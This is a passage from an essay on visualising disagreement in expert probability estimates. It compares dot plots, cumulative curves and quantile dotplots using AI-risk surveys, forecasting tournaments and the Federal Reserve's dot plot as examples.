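Morgan argues against pooling such judgments in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, mainly because experts may have different models of how the science works, so a combined distribution may represent nobody's view. Pooled judgments can also give wrong results when used in a non-linear calculation. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a disaster at zero and another at 20%. Their average is 10%, which implies a 35% chance of getting through ten years safely. But the experts' own figures imply chances of 100% and 11%, which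 average 55%.

Morgan and colleagues also caution against reading a panel like this as an opinion poll, because the organisers choose people to cover the main schools of thought. The number of boxes on each side therefore depends partly on who was invited, and a lone dissenter may turn out to be right. They recommend working through the consequences of each expert's view to see whether the disagreement affects the decision, which is good advice for a panel of twenty but hardly practical for a survey of 2,700 people.

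Separate boxes can also reveal an overconfident summary. In a later study of how airborne particles affect the climate, 13 of 24 experts gave lower bounds below the range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, and seven gave upper bounds above it, even though Morgan and colleagues used a generous version of the panel's range.

### Unlinked dots at the Federal Reserve

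The best-known chart with a dot for each person is the "dot plot" from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It shows where each policymaker thinks interest rates should be at the end of each of the next few years. The Fed began publishing it in January 2012 (Engstrom, 2026, *Anchored to the Dot Plot*).

The chart doesn't show which dots belong to the same person. In June 2026, the median rate projection was 3.8% for the end of that year, 3.6% for 2027 and 3.4% for 2028 (investingLive, 2026). The decline could come from policymakers who wanted to raise rates in 2026 and cut them later, or from colleagues who wanted no increase at all, and the dots could look the same either way.

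When a chart of AI forecasts shows several questions in separate strips, readers can't tell which dots belong to the same person. One strip might show two camps on the date of human-level AI and another might show two camps on extinction, without revealing whether the people who expect human-level AI soon are also the ones who fear extinction. Lines connecting each person's dots would show this for twenty experts, but would become a tangle for hundreds. For two questions, a scatter plot with one dot per person is clearer. AI Impacts' columns improve on separate strips by linking the five parts of a single answer, but they don't link that answer to the same researcher's other survey answers.

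The June dot plot also shows how much one missing projection can affect the median. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reported that only 18 of the 19 policymakers submitted projections. The new chairman, Kevin Warsh, withheld his. For the end of 2026, one policymaker projected a cut, eight projected no change and nine projected increases. Of those nine, three projected a single increase, five projected two and one projected three. The median therefore fell between "no change" and "one increase", a level nobody had projected. A nineteenth dot would have moved it to one or the other.

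The future of the Fed's dot plot is uncertain. Warsh has launched a review of how the Fed makes decisions and communicates (The Straits Times, *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review*, 2026). Hoffman thinks Warsh is probably right that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth (*The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, 2026). But Engstrom found that the Fed's projections had smaller errors than consensus surveys and several market-based measures at many horizons, although they can become outdated between quarterly updates. The Fed still published the plot in September 2026, again without a dot from Warsh (Bureaucracy Times, *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not*, 2026).

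### When a dot identifies its author

The Fed's dots are anonymous, but there are so few policymakers that outsiders can often guess who submitted which. In June the Fed did not reveal who had submitted nothing. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald predicted that analysts would quickly settle on Warsh, a longstanding critic of the forecasts and the only newcomer since the previous round. Warsh confirmed at his press conference that he had not submitted any. investingLive also attributed an unusually low dot from March to Stephen Miran.

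Expert panels are vulnerable in the same way. Seven of the twenty invented experts gave an answer that nobody else gave, so a colleague who had heard one of them mention "90%" at a conference could pick out that expert's dot. Jitter doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the estimate unchanged. Linking each person's dots across questions increases the risk, because anyone who identifies one dot then learns all of that person's other answers.

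The CCSP draft describes a common compromise in which researchers publish the experts' names but do not link them to particular answers. This is meant to reduce peer pressure, especially on extreme values. A well-known dissenter may still be identifiable, however, and experts who foresee this may moderate their answers, so that the chart understates the disagreement. Morgan and colleagues see a benefit in imperfect anonymity, because experts who know they may have to defend their answers to their peers have less reason to slant them. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how unpopular the extreme view is.

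The safest approach is to ask permission before publishing individual answers, as the organisers of the Summit survey did. If some experts refuse, grouping the answers into wider ranges can protect them. The twenty estimates could go into six stacks: three people below 0.01%, six from 0.01% to just under 1%, two from 1% to just under 10%, three from 10% to just under 20%, three from 20% to just under 50%, and three at 50% or above. Every stack then has at least two people, and the chart still shows two camps of nine with two people between them.

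## Cumulative curves

A cumulative curve shows, for every probability on the horizontal axis, what share of respondents gave that answer or a lower one. Like a dot plot, it uses everyone's exact answer, but it takes up no more room for 2,000 people than for twenty. If the estimates are p₁ to pₙ, the height of the curve at x is

F(x) = (number of estimates with pᵢ ≤ x) / n

To draw the curve, a designer sorts the answers and moves from left to right, stepping up by 1/n for each of the n experts. In the invented panel, each expert adds 0.05. One expert answered zero, so the curve starts at 0.05. It rises to 0.10 at 0.0001% and 0.15 at 0.001%, then jumps to 0.35 at 0.01%, where four experts gave the same answer. Two experts at 0.1% bring it to 0.45, one each at 1% and 5% bring it to 0.55, and three at 10% bring it to 0.70. It reaches 1 at the highest answer, 90%.

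```
1.00                                                                           o-

o-

|

o--

o-
0.75                                                                    |

o--

|

|

o--
0.50                                                      o-------

o----------

|
                                    o----------
                                    |
0.25                                |
                                    |
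                         o----------
              o----------
       o------
0.00  -+- //  +----------+----------+----------+----------+----------+----------+
       0   0.0001%    0.001%      0.01%      0.1%         1%        10%        100%
```

### Steep and flat stretches

The curve is steep where many people gave similar answers and flat where few or none did. In the gap between the camps, it climbs only from 0.45 to 0.55 over a hundredfold range, from 0.1% to just below 10%. The low camp's four answers of 0.01% and two of 0.1% lift the curve by 0.30 within a tenfold range, and the high camp lifts it by 0.45 between 10% and 90%.

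Polarization appears on this chart as a long flat stretch around half height, and the height matters as much as the length. The stretch between 0.1% and 10% has nine experts on either side. The curve is even flatter between 0.0001% and just below 0.01%, which also spans two decades, where it climbs from 0.10 to 0.15. But only two experts are at or below the start of that stretch, so it separates a couple of extreme sceptics from everyone else.

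To find a quantile, a reader goes across from the chosen height to the curve and then down to the axis. The curve reaches 0.25 at 0.01% and 0.75 at 20%, so the middle half of the panel lies between those two estimates. The curve is flat at 0.50 from 1% to 5%. Any value in that range divides the panel in half, so the median is 3% only by convention. At 10% the curve jumps from 0.55 to 0.70, which means that 45% of the experts answered 10% or more and 30% answered more than 10%.

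A cumulative curve doesn't require the designer to choose bins or a bandwidth. Changing the axis from linear to logarithmic stretches the curve sideways but leaves its height at every probability unchanged. If one of the twenty experts changes an answer, the curve's height changes by at most 0.05 at any point. Exact zeros set the starting height, and the line, unlike a density curve, can cross the break in a logarithmic axis. Heaping appears as a vertical jump, so readers can tell four people who gave the same round number from four people who gave slightly different answers.

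The main drawback is that peaks are hard to see. The density of answers is the slope of the cumulative curve, so a mode appears only as the place where the curve is steepest. Suppose that two equally large groups have normally distributed answers, with means three standard deviations apart. Their density curve has two obvious peaks, with a trough between them that is about 36% lower. The cumulative curve rises by 0.19 over a stretch one standard deviation wide around each mean, and by 0.14 over an equal stretch midway between them. Many readers would see a single smooth slope. This weakness is more worrying because the ecologists who misread logarithmic graphs also had trouble judging steepness. Cumulative curves show wide, nearly empty gaps clearly, but shallow dips are easy to miss.

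### The tournament's answers in order

Swapping the axes of a cumulative curve gives an ordered plot, with people in rank order along the bottom and their estimates up the side, much like the sorted columns of the Expert Survey. Grilo published both kinds of plot for four questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament, about extinction from any cause, from AI, from nuclear war, and from natural causes other than pathogens. After a reader commented that annual risks were harder to think about, Grilo added graphs of the total risk by 2100 to the accompanying spreadsheet.

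The published percentiles give several points on the curves for AI and nuclear war. They are converted here from annual risks to the whole period:

| Point on the curve | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Starting height, from answers of exactly zero | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5th percentile of the other answers | 0.00009% | 0.0007% |
| Median of the other answers | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 95th percentile of the other answers | 37% | 4% |

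Grilo concludes from the ordered plot that, for the same degree of optimism or pessimism, forecasters see AI as a greater extinction risk than nuclear war. "The same degree" means the same rank in two separate lists, and different people may hold that rank in each. Grilo notes that the conclusion also fails at the optimistic end, where the 5th percentile for nuclear war is about seven times that for AI. The two curves must therefore cross below the median.

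The table also shows that, in terms of ratios, forecasters disagreed more about AI almost entirely because the sceptical half's answers were so spread out. From the 5th percentile to the median, the AI answers span about four orders of magnitude and the nuclear answers about two. From the median to the 95th percentile, both sets span about 1.6 orders of magnitude.

The nuclear curve has a long flat stretch near the bottom, which separates a few extremely low answers from the others. Thirteen of the 161 forecasters, or 8%, put the risk at one in 100 billion or less, including the ten who answered zero. Very few gave answers between there and 0.0007%, so the curve climbs only from 0.08 to 0.11 over nearly six orders of magnitude. The group below this range is too small to count as a camp comparable to the rest.

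### Curves that run over years

Charts of AI timelines look almost the same as cumulative curves of people, with a line that rises from 0 to 1. But the horizontal axis shows years, and the height is the probability that a milestone will have arrived by each year. One forecaster can supply an entire curve. A flat stretch means the milestone is unlikely to arrive in those years, and the curve may show nothing about how many people hold each view.

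The best-known examples come from the Expert Survey. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for the probability that it would be feasible by each of three given dates. They fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed distribution with adjustable shape and scale, to each person's answers, then averaged the heights of the curves year by year.

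The 2023 average probability for machines that outperform humans at every task, from 1,714 respondents, reaches 50% in 2047. The average for the automation of every occupation, from 774 respondents, reaches 50% in 2116. These are the years for which the researchers' fitted probabilities average 50%, which doesn't mean that half of the researchers expect the milestone by then. The average probability would match the share of researchers who expect the milestone by a given year only if every researcher were certain of a date, so that each personal curve jumped from 0 to 1 on that date. The vertical axis therefore needs a label such as "average probability of arrival by this year".

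Grace and colleagues also drew a random sample of individual forecasts to show their range, which is far wider than the confidence band around the average. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts announced in December 2024, shows that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot.

Adamczewski also found that some of the fitted curves misrepresent respondents' views. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three given points. The fitting method often matched two of them closely and largely ignored the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, reducing the chance of a later date from 10% to 0.02%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Replacing them with curves that pass through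 all three points hardly changed the average. The problem is more serious for individual curves, because a curve may show a view that the respondent does not hold.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Averaging forecasters' cumulative curves can preserve or hide a split between two camps, depending on whether the analyst averages vertically or horizontally. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might each give a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2070.

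Averaging probabilities means choosing a year and averaging the heights of the two curves there:

F(x) = ½[F₁(x) + F₂(x)]

Averaging quantiles means choosing a height, α, and averaging the years in which the two curves reach it:

Q(α) = ½[Q₁(α) + Q₂(α)]

| Chance of arrival by | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Averaged probabilities | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
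| 2040 | 97.7% | 0% | 48.9% | 2.3% |
| 2050 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 100% | 2.3% | 51.1% | 97.7% |
| 2070 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

With averaged probabilities, the curve is nearly flat from 2040 to 2060, and only 2.3% of the total probability falls in those years. With averaged quantiles, 95% falls in the same years, and the most likely date is 2050, which neither forecaster expects. Both averages reach 50% in 2050, so readers of a headline that gives only that year cannot tell which method the analyst used.

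*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that the two methods always give the same mean and that averaging quantiles gives the lower variance. The variance of the averaged probabilities is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their central dates. The first term is personal uncertainty and the second is disagreement, as for yes-or-no events. In the example, the sum is 25 + 400 = 425, which gives a standard deviation of 20.6 years.

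Averaging quantiles discards the second term. Cooke (2022) points out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the spread of the result does not depend on how far apart the experts are. If the second forecaster's distribution were centred on 2570 instead of 2070, the averaged distribution would be centred on 2300 and still have a standard deviation of five years.

There is nevertheless a serious argument for averaging quantiles. If each expert's distribution is well calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, averaging the probabilities produces a forecast that is too wide. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested the methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, and their results favoured averaging quantiles.

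Cooke's evidence, by contrast, favors averaging probabilities over averaging quantiles. In 49 studies, experts also answered questions with known answers, so their accuracy could be checked. At the usual 5% level, a statistical test rejected the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 28 of the studies and the averaged probabilities in only two. Poor calibration may explain part of the difference, since only 26% of the 530 experts passed the same test. Averaging probabilities produces a wider distribution, which helps when experts are overconfident.

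Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, found mixed results in other fields and proposed a compromise that averages the curves along a sloping line. An angle of 0 degrees averages the quantiles, and 90 degrees averages the probabilities. In their example, with two forecasts three standard deviations apart, the combined density has two peaks only at angles above about 85 degrees, so most compromises would also hide the camps.

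It is still unclear which method forecasts better, but averaging quantiles is clearly unsuitable for a chart of disagreement because it removes the disagreement. It would also have given useless results for the Expert Survey, where a few people gave enormous numbers. Among respondents asked when full automation of labour would have a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

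### The 2024 redrawing of the Expert Survey

Adamczewski replaces the average of the individual curves with their median. With an odd number of forecasters, taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. With an even number, the analyst has to average the middle two values, and the choice can matter. The new chart also combines the questions about tasks and occupations, with equal weight. The median curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

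Using the median instead of the average makes a big difference at the late end. Under the original method, Adamczewski's curve for the automation of all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. An average can't pass 80% while more than a fifth of the individual curves are close to zero, so a minority of the curves holds down the average for centuries, but not the median.

The median curve can also fail to reflect the views of almost half the panel. If nine forecasters share a curve centred on 2030 and ten share one centred on 2070, the median is exactly the second group's curve. If one person in that group changed sides, the median would become the first group's curve, 40 years earlier. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

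A more valuable change is that the shaded band around the median covers the middle half of the individual curves instead of a confidence interval. The band runs from a probability of 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Adamczewski considered wider bands but found that they filled too much of the plot to convey much. The change clearly helps readers who want to know how much researchers disagree, but the band, like a box plot, can hide a split into two camps.

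Reading each individual curve at a single year solves this problem. This gives one probability per person for the same event, such as full automation of labour by 2080, and a designer can plot those probabilities like any other set of estimates. Adamczewski's histograms for 2040 and 2060 show a large majority of answers close to zero and a tail of higher ones. The histograms for 2080 and 2100 show two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The average curve rises smoothly through those years and does not show the split. None of the histograms for machines that outperform humans at every task is split as sharply.

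These clusters are good evidence of polarization, but they come from fitted curves rather than direct answers about 2080. The survey's two ways of asking about dates produce systematically different forecasts, which may account for part of the divide. Adding a sample of individual curves to the shaded band would be useful, since it could show many lines near the top and bottom of the plot in 2080 and few in between.

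### How non-specialists read cumulative curves

*Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people* (Ibrekk and Morgan, 1987) compared nine ways of showing one uncertain quantity, including an error bar, a pie chart, a box plot, a density curve and a cumulative curve. The 49 participants were well educated but had little or no technical background. They estimated the mean, the chance that the quantity would exceed a given value, and the chance that it would fall within a given range, first without help and then again after an explanation of the displays.

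The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) reports that the cumulative curve was among the best displays for the two questions about chances, because people could read the answers off it. Shown alone, however, it could "severely mislead" them about the mean. With density curves, people tended to choose the peak as the mean unless the mean was marked. People with a rusty knowledge of statistics did no better.

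The twenty estimates show how large such an error could be. Their cumulative curve is at half height from 1% to 5%, while their mean is 14.8%. On a linear axis, the mean is the area between the curve and the line at height 1:

mean = ∫₀¹ (1 − F(x)) dx

Few people can judge that area by eye, and on a logarithmic axis the visible area no longer equals the mean. A designer who wants readers to know the mean therefore has to mark it on the chart.

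Ibrekk and Morgan recommended placing a cumulative curve directly above a density curve, with the same horizontal scale and the mean marked on both. For a small expert panel, stacked dots would work better than a density curve because they show clusters without smoothing. The cumulative curve of the twenty estimates above has the same axis as the earlier dot plot, so it could be placed directly over that plot.

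Even experienced policymakers may not find cumulative curves useful. In 2006, Krupnick and colleagues showed seven former senior officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency several displays of the costs and benefits of an air pollution rule (the Institute of Medicine also describes this study). Most said that the cumulative curve did not help them decide. They found the density curve more familiar, but almost all of them said that it inclined them towards the middle of three policy options. Seven people are too few to settle the matter, but the density curve's reported effect on their choices is a reason not to assume that the more familiar chart is safer.

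## Quantile dotplots

A quantile dotplot shows a distribution as a fixed number of dots, each representing an equal share. In a chart of expert estimates with twenty dots, each dot represents 5% of the respondents, whether the survey had forty or four thousand. The format therefore suits large surveys, where one dot per person would take up too much room.

To draw one, the designer chooses the number of dots, n, and places dot i at

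xᵢ = Q((i − 0.5)/n), for i = 1, 2, …, n

Here Q(p) is the p quantile, the lowest answer for which at least a fraction p of all answers are at or below it. Twenty dots go at the 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5%, ..., 97.5% quantiles. Subtracting 0.5 puts each dot in the middle of the slice of respondents it represents. The software then stacks dots that are at the same or nearly the same position.

*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced quantile dotplots for forecasts of bus arrivals. The dots mark evenly spaced quantiles of the forecast, which readers can count. Kay and colleagues also considered drawing the dots at random from the forecast, but the chart would then look different each time. *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, from the makers of the charting tool Vega, shows twenty dots for possible arrival times. A rider who is willing to miss the bus two times in twenty counts two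 dots from the left and reads off when to be at the stop.

Quantile dotplots could be useful for surveys. An ordinary dot plot of the invented panel of 2,000 needed a stack of 400 dots. A quantile dotplot of the same panel with twenty dots has at most four in a stack, and it looks exactly like the dot plot of the original twenty experts. The format also makes it easier to compare survey waves of different sizes, since each wave can have twenty dots.

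### Twenty experts in ten dots

A panel of twenty doesn't need a quantile dotplot, but reducing it to ten dots shows what the format leaves out. The 5%, 15%, 25% and later quantiles land on the first, third, fifth and later answers, so the chart keeps every second expert:

```
                              o
 o                 o          o          o                  o  o  o o  o
-+- //  +----------+----------+----------+----------+----------+----------+
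 0   0.0001%    0.001%      0.01%      0.1%         1%        10%        100%
```

The two camps are still visible, with five dots at 0.1% or below, four at 10% or above and one in between. But no dot shows the estimates of 90%, 1% or 0.0001%. The mean of the ten dots is 11.5%, compared with 14.8% for the whole panel.

The number of dots up to any point on the axis is n times the share of respondents up to that point, rounded to the nearest whole number. For example, 55% of the experts answered less than 10%, which is 5.5 of the ten dots. This rounds up to six, leaving four dots at 10% or more. A reader counting dots would therefore infer that 40% of the panel gave such answers, when 45% did. This rounding error is never larger than half a dot, or five percentage points here.

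The software's rule for calculating quantiles also matters, because every quantile in this example falls on the boundary between two answers. If the software takes the higher answer each time, the dots are at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. This restores the expert at 90%, removes the zero and gives a mean of 18.1%. R's default rule interpolates between neighbouring answers and puts the sixth dot at 7.25%, an answer nobody gave. A rule that returns only real answers is better for a survey.

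### Countable dots and missing tails

Adding dots makes the chart more complete. For the Expert Survey question with 1,321 respondents, the choice looks like this:

| Number of dots | Respondents per dot | Respondents who may lie beyond the last dot at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 132 | up to 66 |
| 20 | 66 | up to 33 |
| 50 | 26 | up to 13 |
| 100 | 13 | up to 6 |

Seven of the tournament's 163 answers on extinction through AI (4.3%) were zero. A chart with ten dots would have none at zero, because its lowest dot marks the 5% quantile. A chart with twenty dots would have one at zero. Its highest dot would mark the fifth-highest answer, so the chart would not show the four answers above it.

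When a plot has more dots, people stop counting them. Most people can recognise a group of up to about four objects at a glance, which is called *subitizing*. With twenty dots, the groups near the ends of a distribution are often that small. With a hundred, Kay and colleagues suspect that people judge the area of the pile, as they would with a density curve, although counting near the ends is often still easy. Twenty dots therefore seem enough to show two large camps, but a chart about the few most worried respondents needs fifty or a hundred. Printing the lowest and highest answers next to a twenty-dot chart would show some of the detail it leaves out.

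Stacking can also change the shape. In the usual layout, dots that lie within one dot-width of each other go into a single column. If the dots in the ten-dot chart were half a decade wide, the 5% and 10% dots would form one column centred near 7%, and the 20%, 30% and 50% dots would form another near 32%. The only expert with a middling view would then appear to be in the high camp. In *ggdist*, a description of his R package for such charts, Kay explains that the software chooses the column width automatically so that the dots fit the available space. Resizing a figure could therefore change which experts are grouped together.

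Jessica Hullman describes a different problem in *Subtleties of discretized density plots*. Her example shows a smooth distribution as twenty dots, with two stacked near the right-hand end. Someone reading the plot literally would see a 10% chance of a value between about 11.8 and 12.7, and no chance of one between 13 and 14. But the probability decreases gradually, and each dot near the end represents a wider range of values. Hullman considers making those dots wider, but readers might then think they represent more probability.

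An empty space between dots could look like a gap between camps of experts. Suppose the answers of 2,000 experts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10%. In a plot of twenty dots, the last two are at 26% and 37%, with nothing between them, although about 100 experts gave answers in that range. The space between two neighbouring dots can contain up to one dot's worth of people, so a gap is convincing evidence of polarization only if having that many people inside it wouldn't change the conclusion.

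### Two experiments with bus riders

Kay and colleagues tested the format on 541 people, 90% of whom already used OneBusAway, an app that shows live bus arrival times. Each participant saw a density curve, a row of 50 stripes, a 20-dot quantile dotplot and a 100-dot quantile dotplot, each in a different everyday situation. The forecasts came from a model of about two weeks of bus arrivals in Seattle. After a short tutorial, participants used a slider to answer questions such as how likely the bus was to come within ten minutes, before they could get coffee.

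On average, people slightly overestimated the chances with all four displays, but their answers varied more with some displays than with others. For a true chance of 50%, the standard deviation of the answers was about 11 percentage points with twenty dots, 13 with the density curve or a hundred dots, and 16 with stripes. The spread was 1.15 times as large with the density curve as with twenty dots (95% interval 1.04 to 1.26). This ratio compares standard deviations, although the paper's abstract calls it a difference in variance.

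That improvement is real but small, at one to three percentage points. Participants were also more confident with twenty dots than with a hundred (81 versus 73 on a 100-point scale). More confident answers tended to be more accurate only with twenty dots, and even then the correlation was weak. However, participants found the density curve much more attractive than the twenty dots, rating it 66 out of 100 versus 43.

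Reading a chance correctly is useful only if it leads to better choices, which Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested with real money. The analysis included 408 online workers, each of whom used one of ten displays:

- a single predicted time with no uncertainty
- a sentence giving a time by which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of still being on its way (three displays)
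- an interval
- a density curve, with or without a marked interval (two displays)
- a quantile dotplot with 20 or 50 dots (two displays)
- a cumulative curve

Participants decided up to 40 times when to arrive at the stop, and learned after each decision whether they had caught the bus. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for every minute at home watching television and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute at the stop. The coins counted towards a cash bonus. Fernandes and colleagues scored each decision by its expected payoff as a share of the highest possible expected payoff.

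By the last decision, people who saw fifty-dot plots reached 97% of the best possible payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty (95% interval 2 to 8). Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of three points, four less than in the no-uncertainty group. The cumulative curve did almost as well, followed closely by the twenty-dot plot. All three generally did better than density curves and intervals.

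The 99% sentence matched the twenty-dot plot on average, though with less consistent decisions, while the 85% sentence was hardly better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a single number can't be adapted to different situations. Surveys that report only the share of experts above 10% have the same limitation, since a reader who cares about a 1% or 50% threshold learns little from that share.

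The cumulative curve in this experiment sloped downward. It showed the chance that the bus had not yet come at each time, which is one minus the height of an ordinary cumulative curve. Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions during design and chose this one because riders wanted to know their chance of still catching the bus. The equivalent for an expert survey would show the share of respondents who gave more than each probability. For the twenty estimates, the curve's height would be 0.30 at 10% and 0.05 at 50%. This version may suit a survey about catastrophe, because readers probably care most about how many experts gave estimates above a threshold.

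The good result for cumulative curves is encouraging because people often consider them too technical for the public. But participants, unlike someone who sees a chart once in a survey report, had dozens of chances to learn from their mistakes, and their decisions with the best displays improved by about five points over the experiment.

### Elections and other uses

Reading a chart more accurately doesn't always lead to better decisions. In the experiment by Kale and colleagues, participants could pay to improve their chances of winning an award. They estimated those chances more accurately with quantile dotplots, according to *forecast displays that emphasize uncertainty* (2021), but when outcomes varied a lot, they made the least biased decisions with intervals that didn't mark the average.

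*In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on trust in election forecasts. In them, 498 people from US swing states each went through ten simulated presidential elections, two of which the forecast got wrong. After each election, they chose which forecast website to use for the next one. By the end of the first experiment, the average probability of choosing a text summary was 44%, compared with 37% for a 100-dot quantile dotplot and 18% for intervals. In a later comparison of only the text summary and the dotplot, text led by 56% to 44%.

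These figures measure trust, not which display people understood best. They do suggest that a plain sentence, such as "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes", can compete with any chart. Newsrooms also often choose displays simpler than dots. The data journalists in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) commonly showed election polls as ranges, though some mentioned simulation-based displays for the chance that a party or coalition wins a majority.

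Kay, who invented quantile dotplots, co-wrote both bus studies, the experiment by Kale and colleagues, and the election study. The work looks careful, and Fernandes and colleagues registered their analysis plan before collecting the final data. Still, replications by independent teams would strengthen the case for the format.

### When the axis already shows probabilities

In the bus charts, the axis shows minutes and the number of dots shows a chance. In a chart of expert estimates, the axis shows a chance and the number of dots shows a share of experts, so readers can confuse the two percentages. Four of the ten dots drawn above are at 10% or more, and someone used to election forecasts might conclude that the catastrophe has a 40% chance of happening, which is nearly three times the panel's mean of 14.8%.

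Interviews about election charts suggest that this worry is realistic. For *The Backstory to “Swaying the Public”*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2024) showed ten designs to 13 people with experience of election forecasts. The forecast gave one candidate a 74% chance of winning and an expected 52.5% of the vote. Five participants mistook the vote share for the chance of winning, and five made the opposite mistake. Specialists can make similar mistakes, as they did with the predicted vote shares in the first LEAP report.

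Participants were also unsure what the dots represented. Each dot was a possible election result, but seven participants thought it could be a vote, three a poll and three a person. To address this, the researchers printed "1 • = 1 election outcome" at the top of the chart, and Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public?*, used this wording on a public forecast website during the 2022 US midterm elections. Such notes reduced the confusion but did not remove it. From the interviews, the team warned that a chart that works for bus arrivals can cause unexpected misunderstandings in another field.

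That label would be wrong for an expert survey, because the dots there are not possible outcomes. Readers who took each dot for a person would be closer to the truth but would misjudge the size of the panel. A chart that shows 1,321 researchers as twenty dots looks like a survey of twenty people, and one that shows twenty experts as a hundred dots makes the panel look five times as large as it was.

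A caption for the 1,321 researchers could say: "Each dot stands for about 66 researchers. Its position shows their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Nine of the 20 dots are at 10% or more, so nearly half of the researchers gave answers that high. This does not mean that the catastrophe has a nearly 50% chance of happening." Using counts for people ("9 in 20 researchers") and percentages only for the event would also help prevent this misreading. Marking the mean, 16.2%, on the axis would give readers who want a single probability a better figure to use.

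Kay's software can also draw the dots as small human figures, using a special font. These would suit an expert survey better than a bus forecast, since they would remind readers that the marks represent people. They would still need a label giving the number of people per figure.

None of the experiments described here tested captions like these on experts' probabilities. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it showed people how much views vary within the opposing political party, using both a summary display and a distribution. But those views were not probabilities, so readers had no probability to confuse with the share of people who held a view.

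Researchers could test this directly by showing people the twenty estimates and asking how many experts gave 10% or more, and then how likely the experts as a group think the catastrophe is. If many people answered about 45% to the second question, they would be mixing up the two quantities. Assigning different captions at random would show which wording prevents the mistake.

The advantage of countable dots probably carries over to questions about the share of experts above a threshold, because the visual task is the same. It is less clear whether quantile dotplots help people notice camps. The forecasts used by Fernandes and colleagues each had a single most likely arrival time and a linear axis in minutes, so participants didn't have to find two groups or read a logarithmic scale.

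The bus experiments apply more directly to surveys about dates. If twenty dots showed the Expert Survey's average forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task, two would be at 2027 or earlier and ten at 2047 or earlier. Counting the dots up to any year would give the average probability that such machines arrive by then. Each dot would stand for a 5% chance, not 5% of the researchers, so a report that used quantile dotplots for both dates and extinction estimates would need to label them differently.

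## Splitting the estimates by group, wording or scenario

A chart that shows two camps doesn't explain why they exist. The low and high answers may come from different kinds of people, from different readings of the question, or from different assumptions about the future. Each explanation treats the distribution as a *mixture*, a weighted sum of simpler ones:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)

Here f(x) is the density of all the answers at x, f₁ and f₂ are the densities within two groups, and w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the respondents. To test whether the grouping explains the two peaks, a designer draws each group in its own panel. If it does, each panel has one peak, in a different place. If both panels still have both peaks, something other than the grouping causes them.

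### Panels on a common axis

Suppose that ten of the twenty invented experts are forecasters and ten are specialists. Suppose also that the survey team gave ten of the twenty one wording of the question and ten another. The two splits might look like this:

```
Forecasters
                              o
                              o
                              o          o
 o      o          o          o          o                     o

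Specialists

o  o    o

o       o  o  o o  o o

Wording A
                              o
 o                 o          o          o                  o  o  o o  o

Wording B
                              o                                o
        o                     o          o          o          o  o    o o
-+- //  +----------+----------+----------+----------+----------+----------+
 0   0.0001%    0.001%      0.01%      0.1%         1%        10%        100%
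```

The two camps divide almost entirely by profession. The forecasters' median is 0.01% and the specialists' is 20%, and only one forecaster is in the high camp. Wording explains almost none of the split, since each version drew nearly equal numbers of answers from the two camps. But the median is 2.6% for wording A and 5.5% for wording B, so a chart showing only those medians would make it look as if wording B doubled the estimates.

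The panels need the same axis and the same bins or bandwidth. Some software fits a separate axis to each panel, which can make two groups look alike when their answers are a factor of ten apart. Stacking the panels lets readers compare positions by looking straight down.

If one group has three times as many members as another, a chart of counts makes its peaks taller, so it is fairer to plot shares and print the number of people next to each panel. Murphy and colleagues scale the density curves in their panels to the same peak height. This makes the curves' positions easy to compare, but a wide curve then covers more area than a narrow one, although each represents a whole group.

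### Superforecasters and AI experts

Estimates from the 2022 tournament can be split by type of expertise. For extinction through AI by 2100, the median estimate of the 29 AI experts was eight times that of the 88 superforecasters, a gap of 0.9 units on a log10 probability axis.

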